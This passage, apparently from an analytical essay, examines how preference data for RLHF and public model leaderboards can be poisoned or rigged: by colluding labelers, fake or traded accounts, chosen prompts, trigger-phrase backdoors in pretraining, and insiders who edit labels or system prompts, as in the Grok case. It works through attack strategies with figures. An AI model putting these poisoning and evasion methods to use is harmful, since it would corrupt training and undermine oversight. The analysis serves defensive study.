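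Honest votes on other pairs can sometimes correct for an attacker's false votes. Datar and colleagues describe 2020 work by Agarwal and colleagues in which an attacker controls every vote on some pairs and none on the rest. Suppose he controls the votes between A and B, but in honest votes A beats C by three to one and B ties with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should then beat B by three to one, so the false votes stand out. Datar and colleagues consider this pattern of control unlikely in practice, but an attacker with a narrow target would produce it if he could choose his pairs. The correction also needs a response like C that connects A and B through honest votes. Labelers rarely compare responses to different prompts, so a language-model developer may have no such response.

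### Whether the number or the share of false items matters

Adding false data to a training set is called poisoning. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues reported in *Best-of-Venom* that poisoning a preference dataset with false comparisons equal to 1–5% of its size could make a language model favor or disparage a chosen subject.

Theory suggests that the number of comparisons an attacker must add or flip grows with the dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the original dataset's size. For flipped labels, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to how strongly the honest comparisons pull training away from the attacker's goal. That pull adds up over comparisons, so doubling a dataset with more of the same kind should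 roughly double the bound. Both results concern simple policies with fixed features.

Souly, Rando and colleagues got a quite different result when they poisoned the documents that language models learn from before any human feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish whenever they encountered a particular phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data.

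These results are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much honest data contradicts it. To change a model's behavior on common requests, an attacker has to outweigh honest comparisons, and a larger dataset has more of them. But ordinary documents contain no examples of how to respond to an obscure phrase, so adding more of them doesn't dilute the attack. A rare topic is somewhere in between. If the developer doubles the dataset without collecting more comparisons on drug interactions, 201 false answers are still enough to reverse the result on that topic. The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to preference data, but it is a reason not to assume that a tiny corrupted share is harmless.

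### Assigning prompts at random

A developer can stop an attacker from choosing targets by assigning prompts to labelers at random and collecting several labels for each. Suppose 10% of labelers are corrupted, honest labelers never make mistakes, and the majority decides. With three labels per prompt, corrupted labelers win if they supply two or three of them, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

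They therefore have a majority on 2.8% of prompts. More labels lower this share, at a proportional cost:

| Labels per prompt | Corrupted majority if the developer assigns prompts at random | Corrupted majority if labelers choose | Labels needed for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15% | 300,000 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 16.7% | 500,000 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 17.5% | 700,000 |

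On a topic with 800 prompts and three labels each, corrupted labelers would hold a majority of the labels on about 22 prompts on average. They can't raise that number by prioritizing this topic over others.

Error rates are much higher when honest labelers make mistakes. If they pick the better response 75% of the time and corrupted labelers never do, the majority of three labels is wrong on 25% of prompts, compared with 16% if nobody is corrupted. With seven labels, the majority is wrong on 16% of prompts with corruption and 7% without. Corruption adds about nine percentage points in both cases, because a false vote often decides the majority when honest labelers are split. With far more labels per prompt, the error would approach zero, since 67.5% of all answers still favor the better response.

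Collusion also matters if corrupted labelers lie only occasionally. Suppose honest labelers are again infallible, each prompt gets three labels, and corrupted labelers lie on a tenth of their prompts to avoid suspicion. If each chooses independently when to lie, two of them seldom lie about the same prompt, and the majority label is wrong on about 30 prompts out of 100,000. If they agree on which prompts to target, it is wrong on about 280.

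If labelers choose their prompts, collecting more labels per prompt no longer helps. With three labels per prompt, corrupted labelers can put exactly two on each prompt they want to win, so their 30,000 labels win 15,000 prompts, or 15% of the total. This share rises slightly with more labels per prompt, because winning takes two labels out of three (67%) but only four out of seven (57%). To win every prompt on the 800-prompt topic, they need 1,600 labels, about 0.5% of the 300,000 collected.

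Labelers with good records can still carry out this kind of attack. Suppose each prompt gets one label, and 100 corrupted labelers claim all 800 prompts about drug interactions, eight each. They lie on those eight and answer 392 other prompts honestly. An honest labeler picks the better response about 300 times out of 400, give or take nine. A corrupted labeler does so about 294 times, so neither gold questions on other topics nor a learned trust value would single them out. Keeping a separate record for each topic wouldn't help either, because the corrupted labelers supply every answer about drug interactions and agree with each other.

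### Votes on public leaderboards

Product users write their own prompts, so a developer can't assign prompts to them at random. Some of the best evidence on how this can go wrong comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), the site that supplied the comparisons Driss and colleagues used. Its users vote between responses from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

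Arena chooses the two models at random, which slows attacks. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who wants to promote one model and can recognize its responses 95% of the time. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there. But the target rarely appeared, so the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast those 696 votes.

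An attacker who also votes on pairs that don't include the target model wastes fewer prompts, because the target's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations with about 1.7 million past votes that a few hundred new votes of this kind could improve a model's rank.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several manipulation strategies on more than 100,000 published votes covering 55 models. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes moved many models up by two or three places. With up to 10,000 manipulated votes, some models rose by as many as 20 places.

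In the most troubling attack on robust aggregation, the attacker submits prompts that suit the model he wants to promote and then votes honestly. Suppose model A beats model B on 40% of English prompts and 90% of Amharic ones. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are in Amharic and the rest are in English, A wins about 40% of the comparisons. Adding about 2,400 Amharic prompts raises their share to 20% and A's win rate to about 50%. A method that looks for false votes won't find any, because only the mix of prompts has changed. Real Amharic speakers would produce the same votes, so the developer has to decide how much each language should count.

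Fleisig and colleagues also tested adding copies of existing models. Suppose model A beats model B in 45% of votes but beats a weak model C in 90%, while B beats C in only 60%. Without C, B ranks higher. If each pair receives equally many votes, adding C raises A's average win rate to 67.5% and B's to 57.5%, so A moves ahead. In the Arena data, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one target from 19th place to 4th, though most targets rose by only one to seven places.

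All of these attacks were simulated. In January 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. But suspicious votes do occur, and Driss and colleagues report 10,000 flagged comparisons.

A few votes can change a leaderboard's ranking even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looked for the most influential votes on several leaderboards. Removing 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. The researchers chose these votes using the full dataset, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, was much more stable. Changing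 its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists several of Arena's defenses, which are detection of malicious users, automated bot checks, limits on votes from each internet address, and removal of duplicate prompts. It also notes that the site tells companies when testing of their models begins and which aliases the models use, which might make manipulation easier. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* adds that the site was introducing logins. Most of these measures make it harder to cast many votes, but they do little about a real user who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts.

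### Fake identities

Limits on the corrupted share of labelers assume that each account belongs to a different person. If 1,000 honest people have one account each, someone who opens 111 accounts controls 10% of the total. Someone who opens 1,001 has a majority, so the one-half limit gives no protection, even though only one person in 1,001 is dishonest.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argued in 2002 that this problem has no practical solution in a large network without a central authority to check identities. His participants are computers that know one another only through messages. To prove that two accounts belong to different computers, someone has to set a task that one computer couldn't do for both. Douceur shows how this fails:

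- A computer with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten computers.
- If the tests happen at different times, a single computer can take them one after another and create any number of accounts.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, enough fake accounts to meet the required number of vouchers can admit as many others as they like.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak computer can satisfy separate groups of vouchers. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, it can create 100 accounts.

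Tests for fake accounts work only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone takes the tests at the same time, and the number of members who must vouch for an account exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. If they don't hold and each attacker can run g accounts, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of corrupted accounts tolerates only about φ/g corrupted participants as a fraction of all participants. For example, a method that can handle 10% corrupted accounts can handle only about 1% corrupted people if each of them runs ten accounts.

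A labeling platform could apply the same idea by requiring all its labelers to work during the same hour, since one person can carefully judge only a limited number of pairs in that time. This would be awkward for a global workforce, and a chatbot that answers on behalf of many accounts would defeat it.

Douceur's argument doesn't apply directly to a company that hires labelers, because the company can act as the central authority. But the company still has to make sure each person gets only one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to do this. In practice, someone has to check identities manually or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also needs to find and cancel stolen identities.

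### Traded accounts and shared chatbots

People get around these checks through a black market in labeling accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts for Outlier (owned by Scale AI) and other platforms. Outlier requires an identity document and a local phone number. One trader asked a reporter in Spain to supply both so that he could open an account from Kenya, and claimed to set up ten accounts a day. Traders used internet connections that appear to come from ordinary homes in the right country, which would also weaken Arena's limits on votes per address.

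Another contact said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, Outlier's fraud detection catches some of this activity, but one person had still controlled 40 accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and uses behavioral signals to detect fraud. *AI training is booming*, a summary of press coverage, counts at least 100 Facebook groups that offered such accounts, about 40 of which had been removed for breaking the site's rules.

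Pay seems to be the main motive. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya can earn much more through a European or American account. Many of the offers are scams, and an AlgorithmWatch reporter who paid $100 for an account never received it. Because accounts are traded, a verified name may not belong to the person who does the work, and a developer who counts accounts can't be sure how many people are behind them. None of this shows that anyone has sabotaged labels.

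Labelers with separate, genuine accounts can also vote as a bloc if they rely on the same chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model to complete a text summarization task. Their task involved writing, so the share may differ for comparisons, and both workers and chatbots have changed since then. If a third of labelers asked the same chatbot which response is better, and it always picked the longer one, they would be enough to tie a vote in which 75% of the other labelers prefer the shorter response. The chatbot's users would also agree with each other perfectly, so the Dawid–Skene model could rate them as the most reliable labelers, as it did with the three accounts that shared coin flips.

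### Limits on each person's influence

Some public platforms combine identity checks with limits on how much each person can change the result. Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, gives more trust to users with email addresses from approved domains and lets trusted users vouch for others. Its aggregation rule also limits how far any one user can move a video's score.

Like the cap in the blood test example, such a limit curbs exaggeration, but an attacker can still gain influence by using more accounts. If each account can move a score by at most 0.01, ten accounts can move it by up to 0.1. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get a trusted account. Vouching lets honest newcomers in without official documents, but it creates the weakness Douceur described, in which fake accounts can vouch for more fake accounts.

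Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to posts, generally shows a note only if users who have tended to disagree in past ratings agree that it is helpful. A thousand fake accounts with the same voting history would therefore count as support from only one side. An attacker would need accounts with convincing histories on both sides, which is possible but takes longer to prepare.

A developer could use a similar rule for preference data by requiring support from labelers who usually disagree with each other. This would make it harder for a coordinated group to dominate a topic, but it would also disadvantage sincere minorities, such as the patients who need thorough explanations. Every labeler's influence would also depend on which email domains someone chooses to approve and how much disagreement they count as diversity.

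## Overseers who control the labeling process itself

Suppose 100 honest labelers compare responses A and B, and 75 choose A. The developer aggregates their answers with a robust method, which gives A a reward 1.10 higher than B's. An administrator then flips the sign of every fitted reward, so training favors the responses that the labelers liked least. The administrator alone has decided the result, even though the corrupted share of both labelers and comparisons is zero.

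No aggregation rule can prevent this, because its guarantee ends at its own output. If f is the rule, x the collected labels and r the right reward, a typical guarantee has the form

‖f(x) − r‖ ≤ δ whenever at most a share ε of x is corrupted

Training uses whatever is in the file. If g is the administrator's edit, that is g(f(x)), and the guarantee places no limit on g.

The administrator is a privileged overseer, meaning someone who can change the questions, the labelers, the trusted set, the aggregation rule or its output. The definition doesn't depend on job title or motives, so a junior engineer who can write to the label database is also a privileged overseer.

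### What an overseer can change

Each kind of access defeats a different assumption:

| What the overseer can change | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling guidelines | Tell labelers to mark down criticism of the company | Honest answers reflect the reward the developer should learn |
| Prompts and responses | Leave out every question about drug interactions | The comparisons cover what the trained policy will do |
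| Pool of labelers | Hire mostly people who share the overseer's view | Honest labelers represent the users, and corrupted ones stay below the limit |
| Trusted set | Replace some of the expert's answers | The trusted judgments are uncorrupted |
| Assumed ε | Set it to zero | The true corrupted share is no larger than ε |
| Aggregation code | Reverse a sign | The developer runs the algorithm that the theorem describes |
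| Stored labels | Rewrite half the database | At most a share ε of comparisons is false |
| Finished model | Add an instruction after training | None, because the guarantee ends before this stage |

Existing threat models partly cover edits to stored labels. Mandal and colleagues model an attacker who alters a finished dataset, so a guarantee for ε = 1% covers an insider who rewrites 1% of the comparisons. But an insider who can rewrite 1% of a database can usually rewrite all of it. A small ε is more realistic for outsiders, because each false answer takes them effort.

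Overseers who change the guidelines can make the labelers who resist look unreliable. Suppose new guidelines tell 100 labelers to mark down any response that suggests seeing a doctor. Ninety comply, and ten keep giving their honest judgments. A method that infers reliability from agreement will rate the ninety as reliable and give the ten less weight.

An overseer who hires the labelers can change the result even if every labeler is honest. If 70% of future users prefer brief explanations and 30% prefer thorough ones, the overseer can hire 40 people from the larger group and 60 from the smaller. Thorough explanations then win by 60 votes to 40, and a search for dishonest labelers finds none. The overseer can have just as much influence by choosing ε. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, trimming with ε = 40% removes all 40 votes for the less popular response.

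A small trusted set gives an insider the most influence per edit. In the earlier example, 11 trusted judgments decided between a reward and its reverse. If the expert gets eight of them right, an insider can get the reversed reward selected by altering three of those eight, which leaves five correct judgments against six wrong ones, however many comparisons the crowd supplied. Charikar and colleagues assume that no one tampers with the trusted set.

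The manager in the 2016 crowdsourcing theorem has even more power, because Steinhardt and colleagues define an item's true rating as the manager's expected rating. A manager who lies therefore changes what counts as true. Suppose 30% of workers are honest, and another 30% secretly follow a false ranking they agreed on with the manager. If the colluders make independent errors, they meet all the theorem's conditions for reliable workers. The theorem then guarantees that the algorithm selects the items the colluders and the manager want.

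### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In the best-documented case of an insider changing a chatbot, the insider altered the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, rather than any labels. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. Grok began to present theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

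xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that whoever made this change had circumvented the review. The edit bypassed labeling altogether, so perfect preference data and a perfect aggregation rule would have made no difference. An outsider needed 201 false answers to reverse the result on one topic in the earlier drug-interactions example. Here, one edit to a text file was enough.

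xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that in February the company had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

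The prompts did appear on GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported. This lets the public notice a bad instruction, but readers can't confirm that Grok uses the published prompt. In July 2025, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), posted on US Senator John Hickenlooper's website, asked the company which of the promised checks it had put in place. xAI, whose controls had failed, investigated the incident itself, and the public account of the cause comes from that investigation.

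### Whether robust methods only move the problem

A skeptic could argue that robust aggregation is circular:

1. Every guarantee assumes that some part of the process is uncorrupted, such as a majority of labelers, a manager, a trusted set or the aggregator.
2. That part consists of people, or of computers that people control.
3. Those people can lie, take bribes or give in to pressure, just as labelers can.
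4. Trusting them therefore needs the same kind of justification that the method was supposed to provide for labelers.

The skeptic concludes that the method moves the problem of trust without solving it.

The premises are largely right. The two-worlds argument even shows that something like the first premise is unavoidable, because without a trusted part the same data can support opposite rewards. But the premises don't imply that moving the problem is useless. The strongest reply is that a developer can vet a handful of known people far more thoroughly than thousands of strangers. It can interview them, record what they do and have someone else repeat their work.

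This reply is right only if the few trusted people are less likely to be compromised than the crowd of labelers they replace. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has filled the labeling pool with fake accounts and a 1% chance that the administrator is corrupt. A majority vote fails if either is true, which happens about 6% of the time. If the process instead relies on a trusted expert who has a 1% chance of being corrupt, it fails about 2% of the time, because either the expert or the administrator could be corrupt.

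Now suppose the labelers are employees with verified identities, and the chance of a corrupted majority is only 0.1%. The majority vote then fails 1.1% of the time, and relying on the expert instead raises the failure rate to 2%. It also makes the expert a more attractive target, since an attacker needs to bribe only one person instead of hundreds of labelers.

The reply also assumes that others can check what the trusted people do, which is much easier for some roles than others. Anyone with the stored labels can rerun simple aggregation code and compare the results, but they can't use the labels to confirm the assumed ε. An outsider can read the guidelines but may reasonably disagree with their author about whether they are good.

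Trusted judgments are hard to check in the cases where they matter most. Suppose a second expert repeats the 11 judgments, and honest experts pick the better response 75% of the time. If the first expert got eight right and nobody altered the answers, the two should disagree on about four pairs. If someone altered three of the correct answers, they should disagree on about six. Chance often moves the count by one or two, so a single recheck can't reliably expose the tampering. Rechecks by several more experts could, and repeating 11 judgments several times still takes much less work than repeating 100,000.

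Reducing how much of the process must be trusted therefore helps when someone else can repeat the work exactly, as with running code or storing labels. It helps less with decisions about whom to hire, what to ask and which instructions to give, because nobody can settle those by repeating a calculation.

### Dividing control among several people

A developer can reduce its dependence on any one overseer by requiring several people to approve each change. Suppose five people can approve changes, and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. The number of approvals required affects two risks:

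| Approvals required out of five | Chance that corrupt approvers can force a change through | Chance that they can block an honest change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

With a single overseer in charge, the chance of a forced change is 5%. Requiring approval from three of five overseers reduces it to 0.12%. Requiring all five to approve reduces it further but lets any one of them block urgent repairs.

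An approval rule is of little use if someone can skip it, as happened at xAI. Threshold signatures enforce the rule with cryptography. The developer splits a signing key into five shares, and signing requires any three of them. Servers load a reward file, model or system prompt only if it has a valid signature.

Adi Shamir's 1979 method can split a secret so that any three holders can recover it but two learn nothing about it. The secret is the height at which a randomly chosen parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two are compatible with every possible height. Threshold signatures extend this idea so that the holders can sign without putting the whole key on one machine. Someone still maintains the software that checks signatures, so changes to that software need the same protection.

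Signatures control new changes, and an append-only log exposes changes to old records. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of that entry. If an administrator changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. The administrator could recompute all the later hashes, so the developer should regularly send the latest one to people the administrator doesn't control. A log doesn't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. It would reveal the minus sign in the opening example only if it also recorded the code and the fitted rewards.

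In replicated aggregation, several parties each run the aggregation code on the logged labels and compare their answers. If two report that A is ahead by 1.10 and the third reports that B is, the developer can use the majority answer. Three parties are enough to outvote one liar when they all start from the same labels. If they must also agree on the labels by exchanging unsigned messages, tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 parties, so they need a fourth.

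Exact agreement is realistic for vote counts and other simple calculations. But training a neural reward model twice on the same data often produces slightly different results, because processors can add rounded numbers in a different order each time. The parties then have to tolerate small differences, which lets a dishonest party hide small changes.

### When overseers fail together

Byzantine bounds can apply to overseers if each does the same job separately, every action needs approval from enough of them, and no more of them fail at once than the bound allows. The last condition is the hardest to meet inside one company. A method that tolerates two corrupt approvers out of five gives no protection if one executive can order all five to sign.

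Even a small chance of such an order outweighs the benefit of adding approvers. In the example with three approvals out of five, independent corruption lets a bad change through 0.12% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the employer pressures everyone into approving it, the total risk rises to about 2.1%. Requiring six approvals out of 11 reduces the risk from independent corruption to about 0.0006%, but the total stays at about 2%.

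Shared instructions can have the same effect without any pressure. Five honest reviewers who follow the same faulty checklist will approve the same faulty change. Similarly, running identical software on several computers doesn't help if one malicious update reaches them all.

Overseers should count as one participant if the same cause can corrupt them all, just as several fake accounts run by one person should. Suppose three of five approvers work for the developer and two work elsewhere. If a change needs three approvals, the developer's employees can pass it alone. If it needs four, at least one outsider must agree, but the two outsiders can together block any change. Even outsiders aren't independent if the same government or major funder can pressure both them and the developer.

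### What developers committed to in 2026

In 2026, the most prominent commitments were to let outsiders into AI companies to observe and report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Claude's developer, Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

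Anthropic had already published long reports on its models and their risks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who receives only what the developer selects has the same problem. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic provided all of METR's nonpublic evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees.

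The new arrangement gives evaluators more direct access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun work under it. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. If Anthropic treats users' ratings of responses as customer data, the team may be unable to trace that feedback from the user to the reward model.

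Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

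These evaluators would improve the chance of discovering an edit like the administrator's, which might deter it. But their stated duties are to verify, assess and report, which gives them less control than an approver whose signature the company needs before it can proceed.

Redactions can also leave the public dependent on the evaluator's word. The nonprofit METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said that the assessment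 was separate from the embedded evaluator program.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgment. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor often has no clear claim to verify. Parts of the labeling process are easier to audit, because an auditor can confirm exactly whether a stored label or a vote count has changed. The fairness of a guideline is still a matter of judgment, and the public can assess it only if the developer publishes the guideline.

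The evaluators' independence has limits too. According to CNA, experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the organization's need for good relationships with companies affected the design of its review, which let participants withdraw silently.

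An outside evaluator can also have corrupt insiders or be attacked. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. This leaves fewer people who could leak a secret, but also fewer who could notice a mistake or a false report. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

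In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring frontier AI companies to have embedded evaluators, one of five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such a law could let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators, and could prevent the developer from dismissing them after an unwelcome report. To stop a change like the one to Grok's prompt before it took effect, the law would also have to give someone outside the company the power to withhold approval.
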